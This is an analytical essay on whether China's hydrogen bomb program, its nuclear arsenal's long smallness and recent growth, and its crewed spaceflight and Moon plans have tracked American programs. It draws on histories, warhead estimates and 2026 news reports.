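Work on the hydrogen bomb began well before the atomic bomb was ready. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse, which can release far more energy. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, reconstructs the Chinese effort from memoirs, biographies and blogs. Liu Jie, by then minister of the Second Ministry, realized that the Soviets would not share hydrogen bomb technology and that working out the theory would take years. In December 1960 Qian Sanqiang's Institute of Atomic Energy set up a separate theory group so that the work would not distract the atomic bomb designers. The physicist Yu Min joined a month later, and the group gradually grew to nearly 40 people.

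The first official deadline was loose. In January 1964 Zhou's commission proposed that China acquire atomic and hydrogen bombs during the third five-year plan, which ran from 1966 to 1970. After the first atomic test in October, leaders became impatient. In November Zhou asked Liu Jie when the hydrogen bomb would be ready, and Liu estimated three to five years. Zhou replied that five years was too long. By January 1965 Mao was complaining that even three years was too slow.

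On February 3, 1965, the ministry set 1968 as the target for a hydrogen bomb, and the commission approved it the next day. Liu Jie explained that meeting this date would make China the fastest nuclear state to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The benchmark was therefore a foreign record, not any country's current program. Britain then held the record, at between four and a half and five years, so China could have beaten it with a test as late as the spring of 1969, after the target date.

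Pride was probably only one reason for the date. A test in 1968 also fell within Liu's own estimate of three to five years and would partly satisfy Zhou and Mao. Liu's explanation comes from a 2006 article, written four decades later, when China had long held the record. The target itself is also in some doubt. According to the excerpt in ThePrint, the leadership decided soon after the first atomic test to test a hydrogen bomb in 1967. If so, the ministry gave itself an extra year.

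### A dead end and a typing error

The ministry wanted a warhead that weighed about a ton and had a yield of one megaton, equal to a million tons of TNT. Nobody in China knew how to build one. The designers started with a Soviet design called the layer cake, though it is still unclear how they obtained it. In this design, shells of uranium and fusion fuel surround an atomic bomb, but the whole device blew itself apart before most of the fuel could burn. Adding material made the bomb heavier and more powerful without increasing the share of its power that came from fusion.

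Peng Huanwu, who led the research, had concluded by 1964 that this route would not lead to a hydrogen bomb. His colleagues returned to it in 1965 because they had nothing better. They also searched foreign publications for hints, borrowing every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library. They found only one sentence, which mentioned a "brilliant idea" by the American physicist Edward Teller but did not describe it. Photographs of missiles were a little more useful, because the warheads looked like long cylinders, which suggested that foreign designers had not used a round layer-cake design.

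After five months without progress, the weapons academy relaxed its goal in July 1965. It would first build a large layer-cake bomb, light enough for a bomber that could carry eight tons, and shrink the weapon later. In September, Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to use the computers there to work on the large bomb. Their best design had a yield of 830,000 tons of TNT and weighed eight tons. A few kilograms of plutonium would have raised the yield to a megaton, but China would have none available until 1968, so both theory and materials were holding the program back.

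A mistake helped solve the problem. A programmer entered the wrong mass for the fusion fuel, and the computer calculated an explosion of three megatons. The researchers celebrated until they found the error, which had effectively made the fuel 20 times denser. The error led them to focus on compressing the fuel. Ordinary explosives could not compress it enough, so Yu proposed using energy from the atomic bomb to squeeze a separate package of fuel before it burned. The first calculations, in early November, showed that this two-stage design could work.

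Within weeks, at a planning meeting in December, Deputy Minister Liu Xiyao made Yu's design the main route and kept the layer cake as a backup. A new two-year plan scheduled three tests, ending with a full-power hydrogen bomb in late 1967 or early 1968. Yu later said that Liu's quick decision had kept the Cultural Revolution from delaying the project. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and among intellectuals, began the following May.

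### Ahead of France

In the first of the three tests, in May 1966, China exploded a small layer-cake bomb. The second test was harder to prepare, and the political turmoil put the design behind schedule, but on December 28 a two-stage device exploded with the force of 122,000 tons of TNT. The designers had limited its power to reduce fallout. Many Chinese experts consider this the country's first hydrogen bomb, while Western writers usually count the full-power test that followed as the first.

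That final test was due on October 1, 1967, China's national day. In January, Peng speculated that France might test its own hydrogen bomb in 1967, a year earlier than planned. The Chinese designers moved their date forward to July 1, and "being ahead of France" became a slogan in the laboratories. China dropped the bomb from an aircraft on June 17, and it yielded 3.3 megatons. France first tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

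This is the clearest case in the program of Chinese weapon designers changing their schedule in response to a rival's, and it doesn't seem to have mattered that the rival's date was only a guess. But they did so at the end of the project, when the hard theoretical work was done and the new bomb needed only modest changes to a design that had worked in December. At that stage, the team could save a little over three months by working harder. In 1965 the designers still didn't know how to compress the fuel, and the same slogan would not have helped them work it out.

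China was the fifth country to test an atomic bomb, but it covered the next step faster than any of the others.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
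| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2.2 |

China's interval is still the shortest under other definitions. It is 2.7 years if one counts only the full-power test of June 1967. Britain's interval falls to 4.6 years if one counts a weaker two-stage test in May 1957, and the Soviet Union's falls to 4.0 if one counts its "layer cake" bomb of 1953.

But the interval makes China look faster than it was, because it starts with the atomic test, almost four years after China's theorists began work on the hydrogen bomb. The hydrogen bomb took six years from the founding of the theory group to the test of December 1966. The Chinese also knew that such a bomb was possible, which American physicists had had to find out for themselves. And Soviet experts had helped design the production line for its fusion fuel in 1958, although Zhang describes China's bomb as built without foreign help.

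### American pauses and Chinese speed

The United States was the main threat that motivated the program, but its weapons schedule seems to have had little influence on China's dates. Agreements with Moscow, estimates by the Second Ministry, and pressure from leaders for faster results set those dates. The worst delays also had Soviet or domestic causes. The test-ban talks may be an exception, because Soviet leaders gave them as their reason for withholding the model bomb. If the talks were even part of their motive, negotiations with the United States slowed the Chinese program by reducing its foreign help, though they did not make Chinese leaders any less determined.

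Political priority kept the work going through the famine, but it could not supply missing knowledge. The July 1961 orders gave the Second Ministry people and factories it lacked. In 1965, however, Mao's impatience led to an earlier deadline and then five months of failed designs. Priority helped again once Yu had his idea, because the ministry could act on it immediately. Zhao reports that the nuclear program took more than half of China's defense research budget from 1965 to 1979.

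China did not slow its program either time the United States limited its nuclear testing in these years. The United States observed a moratorium with Britain and the Soviet Union from late 1958 to September 1961, and Zhou announced the eight-year effort in the middle of it. In August 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Zhou complained a month later that the Americans had already collected the data they needed and could continue testing underground. China kept to its two-year plan from 1962, which aimed for a test in 1964.

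Neither pause is a strong test of whether China would have followed a real American slowdown. The United States stopped certain tests but kept building weapons, and its stockpile grew until 1967. China was also trying to get its first bombs, so it had little reason to wait just because countries with large arsenals had stopped testing theirs.

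## Why did China's nuclear arsenal stay small for decades and then grow?

The American nuclear stockpile peaked in 1967, the year China first tested a full-power hydrogen bomb. China did not try to match American numbers. Its arsenal grew slowly for the next half century and began to expand quickly only around 2020, when the American stockpile was hardly changing.

China has never disclosed how many warheads it has, so every figure is an outside estimate. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) gives figures for the Cold War. The Pentagon and the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, have published estimates for recent years. The Federation's latest is in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The same team estimates the current American stockpile in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. Earlier American figures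 are approximate and come from declassified US government counts.

| Year | Chinese warheads | Who estimated China's | American warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | A few dozen at most | No firm estimate | 31,000 |
| 1974 | 75, plus tens of bombs for aircraft | Fravel and Medeiros | 28,500 |
| 1985 | Up to 151 | Fravel and Medeiros | 23,400 |
| 2020 | Low 200s | Pentagon | 3,750 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | Pentagon | 3,750 |
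| 2026 | About 620 | Kristensen and colleagues | 3,700 |

Recent estimates of China's arsenal are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can't account for the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads with the missiles they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to new silos. They say the stockpile doubled in about five years, while the Pentagon's figures imply that it nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024. American forecasts also have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, about twice what the Pentagon counted that year. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, argues that independent analysts have made the opposite mistake and underestimated China's warhead technology. If 620 is roughly right, China still has about a sixth as many warheads as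 the United States.

### A few weapons that could strike back

Fravel and Medeiros attribute the small force partly to a doctrine they call *assured retaliation*. Under this doctrine, a country can deter a nuclear attack with a few weapons if enough of them would survive to do unacceptable damage in return. Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow in the months after China's first nuclear test that "to have a few is just fine". In 1967 he reportedly said that once he had six atomic bombs, nobody could bomb his cities. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to counterattack.

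Deng was not always consistent. In 1981 he seemed to suggest that China would match the other nuclear powers, saying, "We will have more if they have more," but four years later the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 50 times as many warheads as China. China's actions fit General Zhang Aiping's remarks from 1981 better. He wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack and launch sooner, and he said the task was not a numerical comparison with the enemy.

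Doctrine helped keep the arsenal small, but for a long time China also could not have built a large modern force. Its first missile able to reach Washington or Moscow, the DF-5, entered service only in the early 1980s. China reportedly had four of them a decade later, and about 20 by the mid-to-late 1990s. They sat in fixed silos and needed long and dangerous fueling before launch. China's only missile submarine of that period, launched in 1985, never went on a deterrent patrol. Making warheads smaller was also difficult. A program to do so ran from 1990 to 1996, and its chief engineer described the work as "climbing the precipice", according to NDU Press (2015).

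The Cultural Revolution also removed many of the people who might have asked for more weapons. The military's main research academy had a staff of 1,000 before the Cultural Revolution and an authorized staff of 300 by 1969. The Second Artillery, which operated the missiles, opened its first research office in 1978 and produced its first systematic study of nuclear operations in the mid-1980s. Until then, weapons scientists turned Mao's and Deng's general ideas into plans for what to build, and no military organization was well placed to challenge those ideas.

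Money was also scarce, but leaders chose how to divide it. China had more money and expertise after the early 1980s, but Fravel and Medeiros find that its leaders' beliefs still kept the force small. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, Jiang Zemin, Deng's successor, said China would keep a necessary deterrent but concentrate its defense spending on conventional forces.

The best evidence that China chose to keep its arsenal small is that it left much of its weapons material unused. It reportedly stopped producing plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that it had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium available for weapons, enough for the recent doubling and perhaps for a total of 1,000 warheads by about 2030. Much of the plutonium for today's expansion had therefore been in storage for some thirty years. Newer warheads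 may need less plutonium, so China might not have been able to build 1,000 in 1990, but it could have built many more than it did. Until the early 1980s, missile delays and lost expertise would probably have kept the force small whatever the leaders wanted, but after that it stayed small mostly by choice.

### The silo fields

In 2021 foreign researchers used commercial satellite images to discover that China was building missile silos in its northern deserts. Construction had begun in March 2020. Chinese state media said the first silos discovered were windmills. There are now 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin for solid-fuel missiles, which need no fueling before launch. China is also building about 30 silos for liquid-fuel missiles in mountains farther south.

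A large silo field makes a surprise attack harder. The silos are about three kilometers apart, so an attacker would have to aim at each one separately, without knowing which ones held missiles. Nobody outside China knows which silos are loaded. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100. According to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) said China had loaded "hundreds" by January 2026. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial images, although crews could have done it unobserved. Kristensen and Korda also write SIPRI's chapter on nuclear forces, so SIPRI is not a separate check on their work.

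The expansion has already slowed. The Pentagon reported that the stockpile remained in the low 600s through 2024 because China was producing warheads more slowly than before. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated 600 warheads, and the estimate a year later was 620. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require China to add nearly 100 a year. It appears to have simply extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023.

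China's missile force had serious internal problems around the time of the slowdown. In July 2023 China removed the force's commander and political commissar as part of an anti-corruption investigation. American intelligence later reported that some silo lids did not work properly, and in spring 2024 satellites photographed covers, probably for repairs, over more than 30 silos at Yumen. This does not prove that corruption slowed warhead production, but the American stockpile had barely changed, so it does not obviously explain the slowdown.

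### Missile defense and conventional weapons

The most common explanation for the expansion is American missile defense. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew from it in 2002 and deployed interceptors, officially against countries such as North Korea. Even a modest defense can threaten a small arsenal. If China had 40 missiles that could reach the United States and a surprise attack destroyed 30, then 20 interceptors, fired two per missile, might stop the remaining ten. With 240 missiles and the same rate of loss, 60 would survive and at least 50 would get through. Once the United States has enough warheads to attack every Chinese missile, thousands more make little difference to this calculation.

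In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) found that the number of American missile interceptors influenced how many missiles Chinese experts thought China needed. They read more than 60 articles from a Chinese military journal and interviewed experts in Beijing, most of whom considered missile defense the most serious threat to China's deterrent. One participant in an unofficial dialogue said China should have 100 more missiles than the United States had interceptors. A Chinese military textbook from 2013 called for more intercontinental missiles and cited missile defense as a reason.

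Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that American missile defenses explain the speed of the buildup. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Reagan announced his missile shield in 1983, or soon after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. American defenses then improved gradually, while the Chinese expansion came suddenly. China also had cheaper ways to get past interceptors, such as decoys and weapons that maneuver in flight, including hypersonic glide vehicles. And if American defenses were the main cause, Beijing had good reason to blame Washington, but it denied that any significant expansion was under way.

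The delay after 2002 is not a decisive objection, because China began fielding solid-fuel intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers only in the mid-2000s, and a government can take years to decide that a growing threat needs a larger response. The scale of the buildup is harder to explain. Cunningham and Fravel found most plausible the experts who thought China might eventually need 100 or 200 missiles able to reach the United States, and they predicted only a modest expansion themselves. China now has 475 launchers for such missiles, though many may be empty.

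American conventional weapons are another possible cause. The United States has worked on accurate, non-nuclear missiles that could hit distant targets quickly, and a president might be more willing to use them than nuclear weapons. Most of the experts interviewed in 2014 did not think these weapons made an attack on China's nuclear forces more likely, because the United States couldn't reliably find China's mobile missiles. They worried more about conventional strikes combined with better surveillance and missile defense. By 2023, Chinese strategists increasingly considered American non-nuclear weapons a threat to China's nuclear force, according to *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023).

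The location of the new silos is consistent with this fear, because all three fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. In 2019, the United States also left a treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, and it showed interest in placing conventional ones near China. Construction of the silos began just afterward, but planners had probably started preparing such a large project earlier.

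### Taiwan and the leader's demands

A possible war over Taiwan gives China another reason to want a larger arsenal. If American leaders believed they could destroy most of China's nuclear weapons, they might be more willing to intervene or to threaten limited nuclear use. Logan and Saunders (2023), in *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, call this motive a "nuclear shield". They tested six explanations by comparing the forces and behavior each would predict with public evidence. They found strong support for the shield, a more secure ability to retaliate, and great-power status as explanations. Support was weak for bargaining among Chinese agencies and weakest for battlefield nuclear use and nuclear superiority.

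This test was useful but did not settle which of the three leading motives mattered most, because the same silos would help China survive a first strike, discourage American intervention and make it look like a great power. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the Minimum*, also sees several causes, including missile defense, American nuclear doctrine and the rapid decline in US-China relations.

Zhao puts more weight on Xi Jinping, who became China's leader in 2012. That December, Xi told missile force officials to build a "powerful" force, a word earlier leaders had rarely used for this goal. According to an article by a professor at the force's command college, Xi also praised Russia for prioritizing nuclear weapons even while its economy struggled. At the end of 2015, he made the missile troops a full military service, the Rocket Force. The next year he visited its headquarters and told it to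 "expedite the pace of development". In Zhao's account, Xi expected the United States to resist China's rise and thought a stronger Chinese arsenal would make it more cautious.

Relations then worsened, which seemed to Xi to confirm his expectations. China's Ministry of State Security reportedly warned in 2020 that the country should prepare for possible armed confrontation with the United States. The five-year plan published in March 2021 called for a "high-level strategic deterrent". That same month Xi told military delegates to "accelerate" its construction, a word the plan did not contain. A program's pace can therefore change even when the written plan does not. But workers had already been digging silos for a year when Xi spoke, so the silo fields more likely began with his 2016 instructions.

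Zhao's best evidence that politics mattered is that many Chinese specialists did not expect the buildup. Shortly before the discovery of the silos, senior experts, including some in the military, were arguing that China's deterrent was still largely credible. Zhao reports that in 2024 many still did not understand the military reason for the expansion. This suggests the order came from the top, but specialists outside a secretive system may not have known the military's calculations. Nobody has published a document showing who chose 320 silos or why.

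Solid-fuel missiles, smaller warheads from the 1990s tests and a large stock of bomb material made the expansion possible. By 2020 China had possessed all three for more than a decade, so they help explain how it could build so quickly once it had decided to, but not why it waited until then. Missile factories and related sites have also grown by 21 million square feet since early 2020, according to a CNN investigation that Kristensen and colleagues cite.

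### What China appears to be reacting to

Between 1985 and 2020 the United States cut its stockpile by more than four-fifths, and China did not cut its own. This is weak evidence that China ignored the American pace, because it was so far behind that it had few weapons to give up. Its fast growth after 2020 is stronger evidence, since China would have had no reason to speed up then if it had been following the number of American warheads. Evidence from Cunningham and Fravel and from Zhao suggests that China responded to threats its leaders perceived, although Cunningham and Fravel disagree with Zhao about whether the main threat was American weapons or American hostility in general.

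For this program, the *y* in Richardson's equation is therefore closer to the danger facing China's own nuclear force than to the size of America's. By that measure, the program is partly a reaction to the United States, after a long delay that China's leader could shorten. Having fewer American warheads would do little to slow it if American interceptors, surveillance and conventional missiles kept improving. It is unknown whether the program would slow if those stopped improving, because the United States has not reversed course on them since 2002.

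Concern for status could eventually make the size of the American arsenal matter more to China. Logan and Saunders expect American forces to set the benchmark for what a nuclear great power should have, and think China might one day seek parity. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the present expansion will lead to parity. Even the Pentagon's highest earlier projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, was less than half the current American stockpile.

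## Have China's crewed spaceflight and Moon plans moved with NASA's?

Spaceflight is easier to study than nuclear weapons, because China announces many of its target dates and anyone can check a launch. The United States has also slowed down several times. No American rocket carried astronauts into orbit from 1975 to 1981, from 1986 to 1988, from 2003 to 2005, or from 2011 to 2020. NASA has also given up a Moon program twice, when Apollo ended in 1972 and when President Barack Obama cancelled a planned return in 2010.

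### The Shuguang capsule

China's first attempt to send people into space began with a feasibility study in March 1966, which Premier Zhou Enlai funded from the first satellite program's budget. By January 1968 engineers had a draft plan for Shuguang ("dawn"), a two-person capsule similar to NASA's Gemini spacecraft. After China launched its first satellite in April 1970, the project's experts proposed putting an astronaut in orbit by the end of 1973. Mao, Zhou and the defense minister, Lin Biao, approved the project on July 14, 1970, almost a year after the first American Moon landing. The air force considered 1,840 pilots, and twenty of them began training in May 1971, as *A Place for One's Mat* recounts.

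Lin, Mao's chosen successor, died in a plane crash four months later. The government said he had plotted to murder Mao. Lin had close ties to the air force, and Mao soon disbanded the astronaut corps, saying that China should take care of affairs on earth first. The project also had no money. An official from the bureau in charge of the capsule recalled that Zhou sent him to the national planning commission for funds, and the commission sent him back to Zhou. The engineers made little progress after that. Deng Xiaoping formally ended the project in August 1978, saying that China "should not participate in the space race" and should concentrate on practical satellites.

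Chinese accounts attribute Shuguang's stall entirely to domestic causes: a shortage of money and the disgrace of a minister. The timing would also fit China following the American pace, since Apollo was winding down then. Chinese histories often exaggerate self-reliance, but this explanation makes no one look good, so there is less reason to distrust it.

### Project 921

Crewed spaceflight returned to the agenda through the 863 Program, whose space experts wanted China to run a permanent station in orbit. In May 1990 they settled their dispute over the type of spacecraft and recommended a capsule. Opponents of crewed flight thought the money would do more good elsewhere and saw no political value in repeating what the Americans and Soviets had done decades earlier, especially since experts in both countries admitted that the returns had been disappointing.

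Supporters of the crewed program appealed to China's status. In January 1991 Liu Jiyuan, deputy director of the aerospace ministry, warned that China risked losing the international standing that an older generation had won. Premier Li Peng reportedly said that nobody could call the program a wise decision, but that China had to make it. Supporters also used a slow pace to argue for starting the program. Admiral Liu Huaqing, a senior military leader, told his colleagues that China could afford it if it spread the cost over several decades.

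Party leaders approved the plan on September 21, 1992, which is why it is called Project 921. It had three steps. The first, according to Xinhua (2021), was to send astronauts into space and bring them back safely. The second was to master docking and spacewalks and operate a small laboratory, and the third was to build a permanent station.

The project's first deadline came from its managers' promise to Chinese leaders to launch an uncrewed capsule by 1998 if possible and by 1999 at the latest. By 1997 the capsule was eighteen months behind schedule, and opponents were again trying to cancel the program. In December, the project's deputy administrator, Shen Rongjun, learned that the Shanghai academy building the engine module could not finish normal testing in time. He told its staff that missing 1999 would put the project in serious trouble. The staff shortened the tests, and other engineers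 converted a capsule meant for ground testing into one that could fly. Shenzhou 1 lifted off on November 20, 1999.

The loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* and its crew in February 2003 grounded American shuttles until July 2005. This was the first time NASA had stopped flying while China had an active crewed program. China had scheduled its first crewed flight for the fall of 2003, and President Jiang Zemin's message of condolence indicated that it would go ahead. Yang Liwei flew on October 15, alone and for one day, although in October 2002 officials had approved a three-day flight with two astronauts. *Columbia* was one possible reason for the change. Others were a Russian capsule that landed 400 kilometers off target, a rocket that exploded on its launch pad in Brazil, and the SARS epidemic, which brought Beijing to a halt. The loss of *Columbia* may have led China to fly a more cautious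 mission, but it did not change the schedule.

### The space station's two-year slip

China approved construction of its space station in September 2010. The China Manned Space Agency, which runs the crewed program, aimed to finish it "around 2020", according to the agency's slides. The official dates then changed several times, according to Space Daily's *China Kicks Off Manned Space Station Program*, Nanowerk (2014), Space Daily's *China plans to launch core module of space station around 2018* (2016) and *China's Moon, Mars and Space Station Missions May be Facing Delays*.

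| Date of the forecast | Launch of core module | Station complete |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Around 2020 | Around 2020 |
| September 2014 | Around 2018 | Around 2022 |
| April 2016 | Around 2018 | 2022 |
| June 2019 | Late 2020 | Around 2022 |
| Actual date | April 2021 | Late 2022 |

The usual explanation for the station's delay is the failure of the Long March 5, then China's largest rocket, on its second flight in July 2017. A Chinese official confirmed in 2018 that the failure had postponed the first flight of the Long March 5B, the version that would carry the station's modules, SpaceNews reported. This explains most of the core module's three-year delay.

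It does not explain why China finished the station two years later than it first planned. By September 2014 officials had already moved completion to about 2022, almost three years before the rocket failed. After the failure they kept that date by building faster. The 2014 schedule allowed four years between launching the core module and finishing the station, and in the end it took about a year and a half. China also cancelled a third small laboratory so that it could move straight to the full station, according to CSIS's *What's Driving China's Race to Build a Space Station?*

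The cause of the earlier slip is less clear. Slow progress on the Long March 5 may have been responsible, since the rocket did not fly until November 2016. Chinese space professionals had also continually contested the need for the station, according to Cyranoski's *China Unveils Its Space Station* (2011).

China approved construction of its space station before Congress passed the US law often given as the reason for building it. The Wolf Amendment, passed in April 2011, barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without specific authorization from Congress. The Standard (2026) reports that China built its own station after the United States blocked it from the International Space Station that year. But China had approved construction seven months before the law passed, and a station had been the program's goal since 1992. The law may have made the project harder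 to abandon, because it closed off the main alternative. It didn't visibly speed the project up, since the next change to the completion date was a delay.

### Constellation and the Shuttle

In February 2010, Obama proposed cancelling Constellation, President George W. Bush's program to return Americans to the Moon by 2020, and Congress largely agreed that fall. The cancellation is a poor test of whether China follows American slowdowns, because China had no crewed Moon program of its own to slow down. In 2007, when NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, said he believed China would land people on the Moon before Americans returned, Chinese officials replied that they had no such plans.

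AFP's *China says manned space station possible around 2020* (2010) offers some evidence that China slowed its Moon plans after the Americans dropped out. It cited Chinese state media as saying that China planned a crewed Moon mission for around 2020, a decade before China's current official date. But the 2020 date contradicted what officials had said three years earlier, and China had no approved landing project behind it. The report also appeared eight months after Obama's proposal, so if China did have a 2020 target, it kept that target for at least those eight months.

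The space station is better evidence of how China reacted. China committed to the station seven months after Obama proposed ending Constellation. Chinese leaders did not treat the cancellation as a reason to slow down, or as an opportunity to start their own crewed Moon landing program.

The Space Shuttle last flew in July 2011, and the United States could not launch its own astronauts again until May 2020. China made only three crewed flights in those nine years, in 2012, 2013 and 2016, although it had an opportunity to pull ahead. Its next came in June 2021, after the Americans had resumed. China was waiting for the large rocket and the space station it would carry, and more flights of its old capsules would have done little to speed up either.

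The station's completion date also slipped between 2011 and 2014, soon after the Shuttle retired. This is the only major change to a Chinese date whose timing fits the idea that China follows the American pace. It is weak evidence, because trouble with the rocket could have caused the same delay. NASA also still had astronauts in orbit throughout, living on the International Space Station and traveling there on Russian spacecraft.

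### Two landing dates

In 2019 the Trump administration told NASA to land astronauts on the Moon by 2024, in a program soon named Artemis. China did not announce an official date for its own crewed landing until May 2023.

| Date of announcement | NASA's target | China's target |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2024 | None |
| November 2021 | 2025 at the earliest | None |
| May 2023 | 2025, unchanged | Before 2030 |
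| January 2024 | September 2026 | Unchanged |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 | Unchanged |
| February 2026 | Early 2028 | Unchanged |
| July 2026 | End of 2028 | Unchanged |

Artemis may have encouraged China to set a date, since China set its date four years after the Americans set theirs. But China had also just finished its space station, which freed people and money for the next project. In The Standard, Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks space programs, calls the Moon China's "logical next step" and doubts that anything would change for China if the Americans were not going.

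*A Place for One's Mat* takes its title from a Chinese expression for having a place among others. It argues that China takes technical cues from leading countries because it wants to join their club, and that Chinese leaders do not see spaceflight as a race with one winner. That would explain why they choose American achievements as benchmarks without trying to match NASA's schedule. But the argument dates from 2009, and China's ambitions have grown since. Kathleen Curlee, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks China now aims to be the dominant power in space, even if its officials avoid talk of a race.

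Since China set its Moon landing goal, NASA's landing date has slipped by about three years and China's has not moved. In April 2025, while Artemis was running late, Chinese officials said that their tests were proceeding "as scheduled", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's moon shot* (2025). This is some evidence that American delays don't slow China down, but a program can fall well behind before anyone has to change a distant target date.

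The Chinese date is also vague. *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (Fan and Li, 2026) gives the goal as "before 2030", while Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) gives it as "by 2030". *China lays out plans to land astronauts on the moon 'before 2030'* (Wall, 2026) reproduces from social media a slide from a conference in Beijing that fall, which gives the date as "before the end of 2030". These dates could differ by a whole year. Wu Weiren, the chief designer of China's lunar program, has also said that the target is deliberately conservative. "If I can do a 10, I tend to say eight or nine," he told Reuters in 2025. China could therefore speed up or slow down by a year without announcing a new date, so the dates of the tests before the landing are more informative.

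### The tests before the landing

China's plan depends on three new vehicles: the Long March 10 rocket, the Mengzhou crew capsule and the Lanyue lander. One Long March 10 will send the lander to lunar orbit, and a second will send three astronauts after it in the capsule. The two craft will dock, and two of the astronauts will go down to the surface.

In 2025, Chinese engineers tested the lander's descent and ascent on the ground in Hebei province. They also tested the capsule's escape system and the rocket's engines that year. On February 11, 2026, they launched a Long March 10 first stage on a low-altitude flight. The capsule broke away in a simulated emergency and splashed down safely, and the rocket stage made a controlled descent to the sea. In July the Long March 10B, a related rocket, put a satellite into orbit on its first flight.

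The next important step has slipped. According to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #258* (2026), a newsletter by the space writer Jatan Mehta, China planned to test the Long March 10A, a smaller version of its Moon rocket for flights to the space station, leading to an uncrewed flight of the Mengzhou capsule in late 2026. In the spring, China in Space's *Long March 10A Debut Moved Up For Lunar Satellite Mission, Report Says* relayed a report that the rocket would fly sooner, carrying a satellite toward the Moon in the middle of the year. On November 24, however, officials said that the rocket and capsule still needed joint rehearsals at the launch site.

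The conference slide schedules the first flight of the Long March 10A and Mengzhou for 2027. The full-size Moon rocket would first fly in 2028, sending an uncrewed lander to the surface. A full rehearsal without astronauts would follow in 2029, and then the landing. If China takes "before 2030" literally, it will have to complete both in 2029.

### Pressure on Beijing

In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II, the first people to travel there since 1972. Dawn's *NASA's lunar success sharpens focus on China's 2030 crewed landing goal* (2026) says American progress put pressure on Beijing to meet or beat its timetable. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had pledged to accelerate its lunar program.

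The reports offer little support for that pledge. The Asia Times article quotes no official making it and relies mainly on the planned mid-year flight of the Long March 10A, which didn't take place. It does quote a Chinese columnist who told impatient readers that China had its own schedule. He expected the rocket and capsule to fly together around November, but that didn't happen either.

In August, less than two weeks after a rare launch failure, China postponed Chang'e 7, a robotic mission to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The space agency cited "prudence, reliability, and absolute safety" (David, 2026, *China's Moonshot Delayed*). The probe must now wait until 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *China delays ambitious Chang'e 7 mission to find water on the moon*). The crewed schedule does not directly depend on Chang'e 7, but the delay suggests that Chinese managers were not willing to take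 many more risks to keep up with NASA.

Since Artemis II, the public dates of Chinese lunar missions have stayed the same or moved later. Leaders could still have pressed for faster work by ordering extra shifts or more money without announcing it, and eight months is a short time in which to change a rocket's schedule. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in April that it was "very plausible" China would meet its deadline, because it has a history of closely meeting such dates. That history is a little worse than he suggests, since China cut tests short to launch its first Shenzhou capsule just inside the deadline and finished its space station two years after the original target.

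### NASA's reason to hurry

China's influence on NASA is easier to document. On February 27, 2026, NASA reorganized Artemis. The third mission, originally planned as a landing, will now stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practice docking with the commercial landers, and the fourth will attempt the landing in 2028. NASA also cancelled an upgrade to its large Moon rocket in the hope of launching it every year instead of every three years. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the agency had to move faster, with competition from "our greatest geopolitical adversary" growing daily. Mehta (2026), in *Everything you should know and track about NASA's Apollo-style Artemis rejig*, calls China the key catalyst for the changes. He adds that NASA reopened its lunar lander contract in 2025 partly because of China's faster progress and partly because of delays at SpaceX, the original contractor.

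Isaacman has kept making the same argument. IANS's *US in renewed Moon race with China, timeline now measured in months* (2026) reports that he compared NASA's target of late 2028 with China's "before 2030" and described the gap as "months, not years". Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in 'New Space Race'* (2026) reports that in October he called for the urgency of the Apollo years. The American side is therefore measuring its schedule against China's target date.

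Isaacman's statements are better evidence of how NASA justifies its plans than of how fast China is moving. NASA depends on Congress for money, so it has an obvious reason to emphasize a rival's progress. SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman* (2026) reports his prediction that Chinese astronauts would probably fly around the Moon in 2027, but the Chinese slide shows only one flight that year, an uncrewed one in Earth orbit.

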